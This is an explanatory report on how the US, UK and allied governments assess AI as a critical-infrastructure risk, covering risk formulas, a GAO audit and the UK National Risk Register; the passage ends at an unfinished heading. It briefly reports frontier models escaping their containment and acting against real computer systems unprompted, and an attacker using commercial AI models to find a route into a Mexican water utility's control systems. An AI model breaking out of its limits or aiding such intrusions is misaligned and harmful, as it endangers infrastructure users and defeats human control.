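# How Allied Governments Assess and Report AI as a Security and Critical-Infrastructure Risk

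## How governments assess national risks, and where AI enters

Most rich countries keep an official account of what could seriously harm them, such as a pandemic, a flood, a long power cut or an attack by another state. Civil servants, intelligence analysts and regulators write these accounts, publish part of them and use them to decide what to prepare for. Since 2023 they have also begun to cover artificial intelligence, partly as a danger in itself and partly as something that alters older dangers such as cyberattacks. This report covers the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the members of the EU and NATO, and close security partners such as Australia. These allied governments focus largely on critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, transport and communications whose failure would seriously harm a country. Each government keeps its own list of the systems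 it considers critical.

### Risk, with and without an adversary

A risk has two parts. Likelihood is the probability that an event happens within a stated period, and impact is the size of the harm if it does. A level of risk is a judgement that combines them. A one-in-twenty chance of a flood within five years is much worse than the same chance spread over fifty. The UK government scores both parts from one to five. It looks two years ahead for malicious acts and five years for everything else because, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), malicious threats change faster. Officials need both likelihood and impact to decide where to spend money. A national blackout is unlikely but would be catastrophic, while local power cuts are common and usually do little harm. US auditors later faulted the first federal assessments of AI in infrastructure for failing to combine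 the two.

For deliberate attacks, analysts usually split likelihood into threat, the likelihood that somebody attempts the attack, and vulnerability, the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) set out this split in a lexicon of risk terms. Multiplying the two by consequence, the harm that follows, gives the formula Risk = T × V × C. In the lexicon's worked example, there is a 5% chance that someone attempts an attack, a 10% chance that staff fail to stop it and a 30% chance that the security equipment fails too. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15%. If such an attack would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $150,000.

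Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The industrial security firm Dragos studied the material the attacker left behind and reported in *AI in the Breach* (2026) that, within hours, Claude had found a route from the utility's office network towards its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The attacker had shown no real knowledge of such systems and had not set out to find them. Attempts to get through then failed, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone reached the controls.

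In terms of the formula, AI mostly raised the threat. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from the US water sector's information-sharing centre, concluded that the techniques were old but that more people can now use them against control systems. The utility's vulnerability turned out to be lower than the attacker hoped. Losing water has the same consequences whether or not the attackers used AI, so a July 2026 cyberattack in Minnesota, which targeted operating technology at more than 30 water systems, can illustrate that part of the formula. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, reported that the town's water tower spared it from worse effects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), at least seven states had reported attacks that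 month.

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is less exact than it looks. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the three terms as a sensible way to break down a risk, but rejected their product as a way to calculate terrorism risk. The formula works for floods, which do not respond to planning, but attackers adapt to defences, so a change in one term changes the others. Suppose AI doubles both the chance that someone tries to attack a utility, from 5% to 10%, and the chance that the attempt works, from 3% to 6%. The chance of a successful attack rises from 0.15% to 0.6%, but an analyst who updated only the threat figure would report 0.3%. If the utility then improves its defences, the attacker may target another town instead, which no single utility's figures will show.

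A simpler difficulty is that nobody has decades of AI-assisted attacks to count. Flood engineers do have decades of river measurements, and even in mature fields like theirs the committee thought it common for estimates to be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. DHS had already conceded in its lexicon that past frequencies generally cannot yield precise probabilities for new or very rare events, so a likelihood figure for AI is for now an expert's judgement. For such judgements, the committee advised writing down the assumptions, recording dissenting views and checking later who was right.

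### Risk assessments, threat assessments and legal categories

A national risk assessment lets a government compare very different dangers. Officials rate a heatwave, a terrorist attack and a failure of the water supply on the same scales, then decide what to prepare for first. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, examined the practice in twenty member countries in *National Risk Assessments*. Britain's assessment is among the oldest. The government publishes a version of its classified assessment as the *National Risk Register 2026*, written for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations.

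National risk assessments have a mixed record. Several European governments, including the British, Dutch and Norwegian, had identified a pandemic as the most serious risk to society, but the severity of COVID-19 still took most people by surprise, as Lidén recalls in *National Risk Assessments* (2021). Identifying a risk does not ensure that a government prepares for it. Lidén also returns to an objection that the political scientists Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty raised in 2012 after studying the British, Dutch and Swiss assessments. They argued that governments presented the assessments as objective when they rested on political choices and limited information. This objection applies more strongly to AI than to floods because there is less information about AI risks.

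A threat assessment is narrower than a risk assessment. Intelligence analysts use it to set out what hostile actors can do and what they intend. They need not estimate an attack's consequences or how well the target would cope, and Lidén notes that a serious threat can still be a low risk where defences are good. Norway divides the work among its foreign intelligence service, police security service (PST) and national security authority, each of which publishes a report early in the year. The Norwegian Intelligence Service (2026) describes its mandate as threat-oriented and says it writes for the sake of public debate. PST says its *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) is meant to give institutions and the public a shared picture. The national security authority focuses more on weaknesses at home, such as complex ownership and long supply chains.

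Companies also read these reports, often through summaries. Havtil, which regulates safety in Norway's offshore petroleum industry, summarised the Norwegian reports for oil and gas operators in *The threat landscape and Norwegian petroleum activities* (2026). In the United States, WaterISAC summarised the intelligence community's annual assessment for water utilities, highlighting its judgement that China is the most active and persistent cyber threat to infrastructure networks. By the time such a judgement reaches a plant manager, it is a few sentences long and usually missing its original qualifications.

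Regulators' risk categories determine what companies must do, whereas scores in a national risk register show planners how worried to be. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels. The high-risk level includes listed uses such as biometric identification, hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, and companies that supply systems for those uses must carry out extensive risk management, as *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) explains. The categories are meant for suppliers, their lawyers and the authorities that enforce the law. They are based on kinds of use set out in advance, so the duties apply without anyone first having to estimate how likely a particular system is to fail.

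In DHS's vocabulary, a threat is directed at something, while a hazard, such as a badly maintained storage tank, is not. A threat assessment will therefore cover a hostile state that uses AI to attack a power grid, but it may well miss an AI tool that misreads a sensor and shuts the grid down by accident.

### Four ways AI can endanger infrastructure

In April 2024, DHS released guidelines for infrastructure owners that divide AI risks into three categories, according to ClearanceJobs. The first is attacks using AI, in which people use it to plan, improve or scale up physical attacks or cyber intrusions, as the Monterrey attacker did. The second is attacks on AI systems that support infrastructure. For example, an intruder could feed false readings to a model that a utility relies on to detect leaks. The third is failures of design or implementation, in which a poorly planned or poorly run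 AI tool malfunctions and unintentionally disrupts service. DHS kept these categories in a voluntary framework later that year. No comprehensive regulation of AI in infrastructure existed at the time, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

Security officials give most of their attention to the first category. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. The results mainly reflect the views of American insiders, since 87% of respondents had worked or were working for the US government. Respondents were much less sure about accidents. When asked whether operators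 could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour, 48% answered that it depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible.

Several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026 did not fit neatly into DHS's scheme. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, broke out of the boundaries meant to contain them and acted against real computer systems. To the victim, this looks like a cyberattack. But no hostile person ordered it, so the closest category is a failure of design or implementation, which DHS described in terms of malfunctions and unintended consequences. The category an agency chooses determines whether it looks for a culprit or a bug, and can determine which office gets the case.

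Dependence on AI should be a fourth category of risk. A water company may let an AI service schedule its pumps and, after a year or two, no longer employ anyone who can do the job by hand. An outage would then disrupt the company even if nobody attacked it and the model made no mistakes. Losing the data centres that run the model would cause the same problem, as would a disruption to the supply of specialised chips over a longer period. One could stretch DHS's third category to cover dependence, but the remedy is spare capacity and trained staff, and more testing of the model would not help.

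The UK government has come closest to scoring this kind of danger. Its 2026 register has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. It has two more for data infrastructure, one for a cyberattack and one for other disruption. None of the three has AI in its name. A separate analysis of long-term risks covers reliance on global supply chains, where chips would belong.

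The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers, describes how officials' views of AI affect their risk assessments. Officials who think AI is mostly hype will discount the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Those who regard it as an ordinary technology expect defenders to catch up over a couple of decades, while those who expect superintelligence fear autonomous attacks beyond human control soon. Assessors can therefore reach very different likelihoods from the same evidence, and they rarely write down which view they hold.

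### From ethics to security, 2023 to 2026

At the start of 2023, AI policy was mainly the work of ethics boards, data-protection offices and consumer regulators. A typical example was the UK government's white paper of that March, which set five broad principles and asked existing regulators to apply them. Security institutions became involved gradually. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and secure AI, which led to the DHS guidelines of April 2024, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. In July 2025 the British government published its first *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 long-running pressures,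 including AI, rather than sudden emergencies. By July 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was writing to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee about frontier models, and after that summer's incidents a US House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection asked OpenAI for a briefing. The older concerns remain, and EU law still puts hiring software in the same high-risk class as critical infrastructure.

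### Eight cases

Eight cases show how governments have approached these risks. The first two are national assessments, the US sector-by-sector reviews of AI and the UK's risk register. The third covers intelligence assessments by the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and the fourth covers the EU's rules for AI in critical infrastructure. The fifth covers allied agencies' joint guidance and model testing, and the sixth covers how the US government has begun to control the release of frontier models that its allies rely on. The last two are a proposal to make AI its own critical-infrastructure sector and an incident involving an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics system.

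These cases were selected because together they cover all three kinds of output, both peacetime planning and a live incident, and both governments that build frontier models and governments that buy access to them. Each also has enough of a public record to examine, which biases the selection towards governments that publish a lot.

The questions for each government are who assesses the risks, by what method, what they publish, and what is missing. The last is the hardest to answer from outside. The UK government says it keeps some highly sensitive risks out of its register, so a gap in a public document may mean that officials assessed a risk and withheld the result, or that nobody has assessed it yet.

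## The US sector risk assessments of AI and their audit

On 30 October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the country's critical infrastructure. The work fell to the sector risk management agencies, which oversee the 16 sectors into which US policy divides that infrastructure. The Treasury, for example, is responsible for financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. Nine agencies had to report to DHS by 29 January 2024, and then every year. Elections, officially part of the government facilities sector, had a separate assessment, which brought the total to 17 assessments.

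The fullest public account of the assessments is *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Most agencies worked from a template sent in late 2023 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that coordinates infrastructure protection. The template had sections for the agency's method, its sector's uses of AI, the risks and the possible mitigations, but it did not include questions about how likely each risk was, how serious it was overall or which mitigation addressed it.

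CISA also sent a guide with the three risk categories that DHS later published, which include attacks using AI. This widened the task, because the order asked about "potential risks related to the use of AI in critical infrastructure sectors", as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Taken literally, that wording covers the AI that banks and utilities run themselves, but not criminals' use of AI against them.

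The agencies delivered all 17 assessments. Nearly all the agencies had asked industry for help through the sector coordinating councils, which companies run to deal with government, and 17 of the 18 councils confirmed this to the auditors. DHS then drew on the results for its April 2024 guidelines. Together, the agencies had listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, such as forecasting demand or spotting unusual events. They reported that companies had mostly adopted AI for work already partly automated, and that more complex uses were still to come.

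### What the auditors counted

GAO's auditors used existing federal guidance, much of it from the standards agency NIST, to identify six activities that an assessment of AI risk should contain. They checked the list with experts, including some at DHS, and scored every assessment on each activity. An activity was "fully addressed" if the assessment included all its elements, "partially addressed" if it included at least one but not all, and "not addressed" if it included none. GAO did not disclose individual sectors' scores because the assessments might contain sensitive information.

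| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partially |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | none |
| Identify potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partially, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 17 partially or not at all |
| Identify mitigation strategies | 16 | 1 not at all |
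| Map mitigation strategies to risks | 0 | 7 partially, 10 not at all |

The agencies described AI in their sectors and listed sensible precautions, but they did not judge how serious the risks were. Only one of the 17 assessments gave any likelihood, and it must have left out threats, vulnerabilities or impact, since no assessment covered all four. None measured both likelihood and impact, so none gave a level of risk.

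The assessments recommended reasonable mitigations, but agencies rarely connected them to particular dangers. One assessment recommended testing AI systems, keeping backup systems and installing a kill switch for a compromised model. Another recommended tracking the sources of a model's data to check that nobody had tampered with it. One agency wrote that there were several strategies for keeping networks reliable when AI helps run them, but did not name any. GAO attributed such gaps partly to the lack of a stated level of risk, but this agency could have linked its strategies to dangers without any figures.

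GAO checked whether the elements were present but not whether they were correct, so an assessment with invented probabilities could have scored better than one that explained why it had none. GAO's definitions of likelihood could also cause confusion. In the third activity, likelihood means the probability that a given threat is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability. That is close to what DHS's lexicon calls vulnerability, and it leaves out how often anyone tries. For the level of risk, GAO used the broader probability that the event occurs. An agency could therefore have supplied the first probability and still lacked the one it needed to determine the level of risk.

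The agencies told the auditors that ninety days was too short and that uses of AI were changing so fast that even listing them was hard. CISA officials added that they had concentrated on uses and the risks of each because historical data was scarce and might remain so. Most agencies also pointed out that they had followed the DHS guidance.

The guidance best explains the results, because agencies as different as the Department of Agriculture and the Department of Defense left out the same things, which were also missing from the template. Rushing would explain thin assessments, but not these shared omissions. The shortage of data makes it hard to calculate exact probabilities, but an agency can still give a range or rank its risks.

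### Why mitigations need a level of risk

A hypothetical water company can afford either to train staff against AI-written scam emails or to add a manual backup for an AI tool that controls how much chlorine goes into the water, but not both. The chance of a successful scam is 20% a year, and one would cost $1 million, while a chlorine failure would cost $50 million. The two precautions cost the same, and each would halve the chance of the event it guards against.

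Training saves the company an expected $100,000 a year. The backup's expected savings depend on how likely the chlorine failure is. At 1% a year, the backup saves $250,000 and is the better purchase, but at 0.1% it saves only $25,000. An assessment like those agencies produced in January 2024 would identify both dangers, describe the harm and list both precautions, but it would not help the company choose between them.

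The company does not need an exact probability either. The two precautions are worth the same when the chance of a chlorine failure is 0.4% a year, so an expert only has to judge whether the true figure is above or below that. This weakens the argument that estimating likelihoods is pointless until there are decades of incidents to count. If the expert cannot make that judgment, the company at least knows what it should find out before it spends the money.

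Some precautions make sense without this arithmetic. The president's science advisers, PCAST (2024), recommended in a report on cyber-physical systems that the government set minimum delivery objectives for essential services. An operator would plan to maintain a basic level of service without having to predict what might disrupt it. But somebody would still have to decide which services to protect first and how much to spend on them, and knowing which failures are likely helps with that.

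### The second round and the missing guidance

DHS started to improve the process before the audit was published. In August 2024, CISA sent every agency a new template for identifying specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. The template linked mitigations to uses of AI and allowed percentages or rankings. GAO found that it closed most of the gaps but still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk.

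In November, DHS issued the voluntary *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which recommends safety and security practices to infrastructure owners and operators. According to CISA officials, it addressed impact but not likelihood. It was the third DHS document in about a year to omit likelihood.

GAO recommended in December 2024 that DHS quickly fix its guidance and share it with all the agencies. DHS agreed and promised the additional guidance by 31 March 2025. But the second round of assessments was due by the end of January, so agencies would have had to complete it with the August template.

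Agencies probably did not complete a second round of AI risk assessments. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which required the assessments, on 20 January 2025, days before the deadline. Some agencies may already have finished their work, but GAO's later update on its recommendation does not mention a second round. The January 2024 assessments appear to be the only ones that have been described publicly. A defence act that Congress passed in 2021 still requires agencies to assess risks to their sectors in general, but the requirement to assess AI every year came from the order.

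Another directive could have kept the work going without the executive order. In April 2024, Biden had issued National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which replaced the 2013 policy on protecting infrastructure, confirmed the 16 sectors and made CISA the national coordinator. CISA's *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats* described a new cycle in which agencies and their partners would identify risks within and across sectors. The cycle was supposed to end in a 2025 national plan, the first since 2013. In its guidance for the cycle, DHS told agencies to manage the risks of AI.

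That cycle stopped too. In March 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which shifts responsibility for preparedness towards states and local governments, and the administration paused NSM-22 while it reviewed federal policy. GAO still listed its recommendation as open in February 2026. DHS had told the auditors that final interagency guidance would not arrive until June 2026 and that agencies would then need more time to apply it. DHS now expected to finish by 31 March 2027, two years later than it had first promised and more than three years after the original assessments.

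The White House released its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) in June 2026. The consultant Mary Scott Nabers (2026), in *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness*, traces it to Executive Order 14239. The strategy sets out principles and gives no instructions to particular agencies. In it, the White House promised a National Risk Register, fewer advisory bodies and a revision of "risk assessment requirements", without saying what the new requirements would be. The strategy does not mention NSM-22 or the sector assessments, and it discusses AI only as something to build and adopt. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the interagency guidance that DHS had described, or of a replacement for NSM-22.

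A planned register of infrastructure risks may eventually serve some of the same purposes as the sector risk assessments. CISA's strategy, released on 26 October 2026, commits the agency to helping the White House develop the register, which would identify and quantify those risks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. CISA also intends to lead national analysis on securing new technologies, including superintelligence, as Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026) reports. The agency has 180 days to produce an implementation plan, which puts the deadline in late April 2027, after the date by which DHS expects to have satisfied GAO.

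The new approach could repeat the old problem. CISA plans to concentrate on infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage, which is a ranking by impact. It also wants to give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", which could push accidents involving AI down the list. The White House wants to quantify risk without "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". That is sensible, but with so few past incidents, officials cannot tell which AI scenarios are speculative without an estimate of how likely they are.

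Any new assessment would also need information from industry, since companies own much of the infrastructure and know where they use AI. In March 2025, DHS ended the arrangements that had let companies and officials discuss such matters confidentially since 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Geller's *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (July 2026) reported that DHS had proposed a replacement after a backlash from experts and infrastructure operators.

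### Carnegie's case for building in resilience

Companies kept adopting AI while the federal process stood still. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that they are adopting it faster than anyone can make it safe. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and opened themselves to cyberattacks that they still struggle to contain. The paper argues that the stakes are higher this time. When a bank's model fails, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, but a failure in an AI-enabled control system could cut off electricity or water.

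Pendleton and colleagues are concerned in large part with dependence. AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, but it also needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. For example, if a storm cut power to a data centre running the software a grid operator uses to balance supply, the outage would be harder to end. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would deepen the dependence.

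Sector-by-sector assessments are badly suited to finding such loops, because an energy assessment would cover the grid operator's software and an information technology assessment would cover the data centre. CISA compared the sectors' reports in 2024, but it mainly produced a profile of common uses and adoption patterns.

Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies act now, before AI is too deeply embedded to change cheaply, by applying what people already know about introducing new technology into critical systems. They believe the current investment boom can bear the extra cost. Kolasky's separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, makes more specific recommendations about the infrastructure behind AI. He wants operators to map it, strengthen it and run stress tests to check that one failed component cannot bring down the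 rest. Kolasky is the executive responsible for critical infrastructure at Exiger, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, reached a similar view after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, the coalition recommends making operational resilience a central aim of US policy on AI security.

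Resilience has a practical advantage over the 2024 assessments because trained staff and spare capacity help whatever the cause of an AI failure. The argument for urgency is harder to check because it relies on a comparison with the internet and a judgement about how deeply operators depend on AI. In January 2024, agencies described modest uses of AI in work that was already partly automated. By December 2026, the Carnegie paper described AI as becoming indispensable. Adoption probably did move that fast, but a second and third round of assessments would have shown in which sectors it did, and how many operators could still manage without AI.

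### Are the assessments just paperwork?

Some people doubt that such exercises reduce risk. The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, written for the security trade press, favours making AI its own sector but warns that rigid checklists go out of date almost immediately. It recommends flexible, outcome-based thresholds and plans for recovering quickly from successful attacks.

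The history of federal infrastructure lists supports the sceptics. The DHS database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 by 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. The Congressional Research Service recounts that San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York listed its subway stations separately. Nobody could be sure that the database included the truly critical sites. Some states later refused to take part because of the cost.

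The AI assessments had some of the same faults. Officials listed uses of AI without a common measure of importance, much as DHS had once listed assets. The agencies that wrote the assessments also had limited power to make companies act on them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the drivers seat over critical infrastructure* describes sector agencies as mainly non-regulatory, and notes that even NSM-22 acknowledged that voluntary approaches had not achieved enough.

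Still, within three months, DHS had used the first round of assessments to write guidelines that any utility could follow. There is no public evidence on how many utilities followed them, or whether they made anyone safer, so neither side can prove its case. Calling the agencies' assessments "paperwork" is a little harsh but mostly fair.

The SC Media commentary's argument is weaker as a case for having no assessments. The commentary prefers risk thresholds, but an operator needs some estimate of likelihood and impact to tell whether it has crossed one. It suggests aligning the thresholds with DHS's 2024 framework, which leaves out likelihood. Planning for recovery also requires deciding what to restore first. The most wasteful part of the 2024 exercise was that agencies did the slow work of finding out where their sectors used AI, then stopped before the step needed to decide what to do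 about it. A better template would have prevented this with little extra effort.

But a better method would not guarantee that anyone used the results. After petting zoos were found in the national asset database, Congress ordered quality controls and a separate list of the most important assets, which had 1,404 entries by May 2021. A year later, GAO reported that CISA and others it interviewed still found the results "of little use".

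## AI in the United Kingdom's National Risk Register

The British government has an established way of scoring how likely a danger is and how much harm it would do, which American agencies lacked in 2024, but it does not apply that method to AI itself. The July 2026 edition of the National Risk Register, which lists 95 risks, treats AI as a long-running pressure that makes other dangers worse. The technology department keeps a separate register of AI risks, but little about it is public.

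### How officials score a risk

The register is based on a classified assessment called the National Security Risk Assessment. Each risk is assigned to a lead government department, which is responsible for the subject day to day and would run the response in an emergency. The department estimates the risk's likelihood and impact, and panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the result, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Officials used 25,000 pieces of data for the full assessment they finished in autumn 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's 2023 edition of the register.

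Departments score a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. The choice of scenario matters because planners prepare for the scenario they are given. Before COVID-19, the pandemic scenario assumed influenza, but officials have since widened it to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

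Each score has a fixed meaning.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant |
| 5 | above 25% | catastrophic |

The likelihood percentages cover two years for malicious acts but five for other risks, so readers cannot directly compare the likelihood of a cyberattack with that of a flood. Officials assess impact across seven areas of harm: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe harms drive the overall score. A moderate impact can mean up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

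These likelihood bands are too wide to show most of the effect AI might have on the chance of an attack. The top of each middle band is five times the bottom, so AI could quadruple the chance of a particular cyberattack, from 6% to 24%, without changing its published likelihood. A smaller rise, from 4% to 6%, would move it up a band.

The likelihood labels can also mislead. The UK Government's guide to the 2026 register calls a likelihood of 5–25% "High", but Infosecurity Magazine gives the label for the same band as "highly unlikely". "High" makes sense because few national emergencies are that likely, and "highly unlikely" makes sense because an event with a 10% chance will probably not happen. A manager who saw only one of the labels could misjudge the risk.

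### AI as a chronic risk

AI first appeared in the register in August 2023. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reported that officials linked it to harmful misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness. They classed it as a chronic risk, but CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a "chronic risk" to its national security* (2023) noted that they gave no detailed assessment of how it could threaten the country. Darren Jones, then an opposition Labour MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and urged the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to have a dedicated group within the National Security Council track the danger. By July 2026 Jones was Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, and the new edition he presented to Parliament still classed AI as a chronic risk.

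The UK government defines an acute risk as a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack, and a chronic risk as a continuous challenge that wears down the economy, security or way of life over years. Besides AI, chronic risks include climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science decided that probabilities were a poor way to assess chronic risks, which are systemic and have no obvious start or end, so they developed another method for the UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025.

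The assessors reviewed the literature on each risk and asked officials and academics to challenge their interpretation. They then used existing government scenarios and workshops to explore how the risk might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other. They described each risk in a few pages, without scoring its likelihood or impact.

The analysis also includes an exercise for businesses. A firm picks several chronic risks, writes a short story about how they might combine, and considers the consequences one year, two to three years, three to five years and up to twenty years ahead. In the government's own example, AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and severe, and firms try to hire more defenders but cannot find enough skilled people. The exercise is a good way to notice that a cyber problem may also be a training problem, but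 it does not show whether a firm should spend more on training or on backups.

The chapter on AI concentrates on frontier models, though much of it applies to AI more broadly. It covers biased decisions, deliberate corruption of training data, fraud, child sexual abuse material, disinformation, job losses and a shrinking tax base. It links AI to the acute risks of cyberattack, which AI could make more sophisticated, and of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, since someone might use a frontier model to design a bioweapon. Its longer-term uncertainties are employment and an international AI arms race. The chapter does not mention loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

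The government described the analysis as a snapshot and plans another before the end of this Parliament, which could run until 2029. The AI chapter predates the summer of 2026, when frontier models broke into outside systems without anyone telling them to, and its replacement could be almost three years away.

For now, the register's scores are supposed to reflect AI through evidence from government departments. At every update, each department must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in its acute risks and make them worse. This rule is sensible and probably the most important thing the government does about AI in the register, but outsiders cannot see how well departments follow it. The guide explains that AI can automate cyberattacks, speed them up and let less skilled people attempt them, but it gives no figure for how much this has changed any score. The National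 Cyber Security Centre publishes its forecast of AI's effect on cyberattacks as an intelligence judgement, not as an entry in the register.

### The new digital entries

The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Seven risks are new, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* linked the new cyberattack risks to "a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence". On digital failure, the guide similarly argues that advances in technology and AI have left people reliant on vulnerable systems.

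The scenarios, as Infosecurity Magazine summarises them, do not depend on AI. In one, a sophisticated attacker hits one or more colocation data centres, buildings where many companies rent space for their servers, and steals customer information and intellectual property. Services take days to weeks to recover, and the information could take years to restore. In another, an attacker gets into a water company's operational technology and installs destructive software, so the company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. Water and wastewater services for a large population could take several months to recover, and people could die. A third attack compromises police systems and investigations.

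Officials gave all three attacks a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, but they may not have scored each one separately. In the 2023 edition, cyberattacks on different kinds of infrastructure shared one averaged position on the risk matrix, according to the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* page on electricity, even though losing the electricity network would disrupt every other critical system. If officials averaged again in 2026, the score for water is a poor guide to the risk to water systems. Averaging might also explain why the new edition still rates a cyberattack that stops a water company from controlling its equipment for months as moderate, although officials raised the impact of a water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water to catastrophic.

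The "Digital resilience failure" entry, which draws on the IT outage of July 2024, covers accidents in which a faulty update or similar failure shuts down communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting, along with many phones and smart devices. The risk matrix in the government's guide gives this entry, and the one for accidental disruption to data infrastructure, a likelihood of 5–25% and a significant impact. Officials therefore expect a serious accident in the country's digital systems to do more harm than a typical cyberattack on them. The two kinds of event appear equally likely but are not, because the likelihood of accidents is assessed over five years and that of attacks over two.

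Neither accident entry is specifically about AI, but an AI failure would fit most naturally under them. If thousands of organisations relied on one company's model to handle customer requests and manage their networks, and a bad update made it unusable for three days, emergency planners would face much the same problem as they did in July 2024. If an AI agent caused the outage by deleting files or locking out administrators, someone would have to stop the agent as well as restore the service, and the published scenario gives planners little help with that.

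### The technology department's AI risk register

On 20 February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary records. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied five days later without saying yes or no. He said that the government keeps all the register's risks under review so that they are the best scenarios for emergency planning, and that it already covers AI as a chronic risk. He also mentioned the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's AI risk register, which covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes "AI-loss-of control scenarios".

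The register seems to have come from a commitment in the government's 2023 white paper on AI to set up a central function to identify and monitor AI risks. Jarvis did not say whether the new register was public, and gave no title or link for it. The department does not appear to have published it, in full or in summary, by December 2026.

The public knows that British officials have written loss-of-control scenarios, but not what happens in them. It is also unclear whether the department rates their likelihood and impact on the national scales, or who would lead the response. Mohamed also asked how departments were coordinating their preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in March that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the AI Security Institute was researching it.

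There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how an AI system could evade its controls might help someone build such a system, and companies may have supplied information in confidence. But the government already publishes a register of terrorist and state attacks without the classified details. In the Chronic Risks Analysis, it listed end-to-end encryption as one of the 26 risks but left out the analysis, which it said was under review. The technology department could similarly list its scenarios with their scores and withhold the rest.

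MPs have made the same complaint about a related subject, Britain's dependence on foreign technology. In a letter published in April by the Green MP Sian Berry (2026), the signatories argued that secrecy about the government's handling of chronic risks was holding back debate on this dependence. They contrasted this secrecy with open discussion in other European countries, but accepted that some material had to stay secret. They also asked the government to add acute risks that explicitly cover other states interfering in British digital systems.

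### Should officials score an AI scenario?

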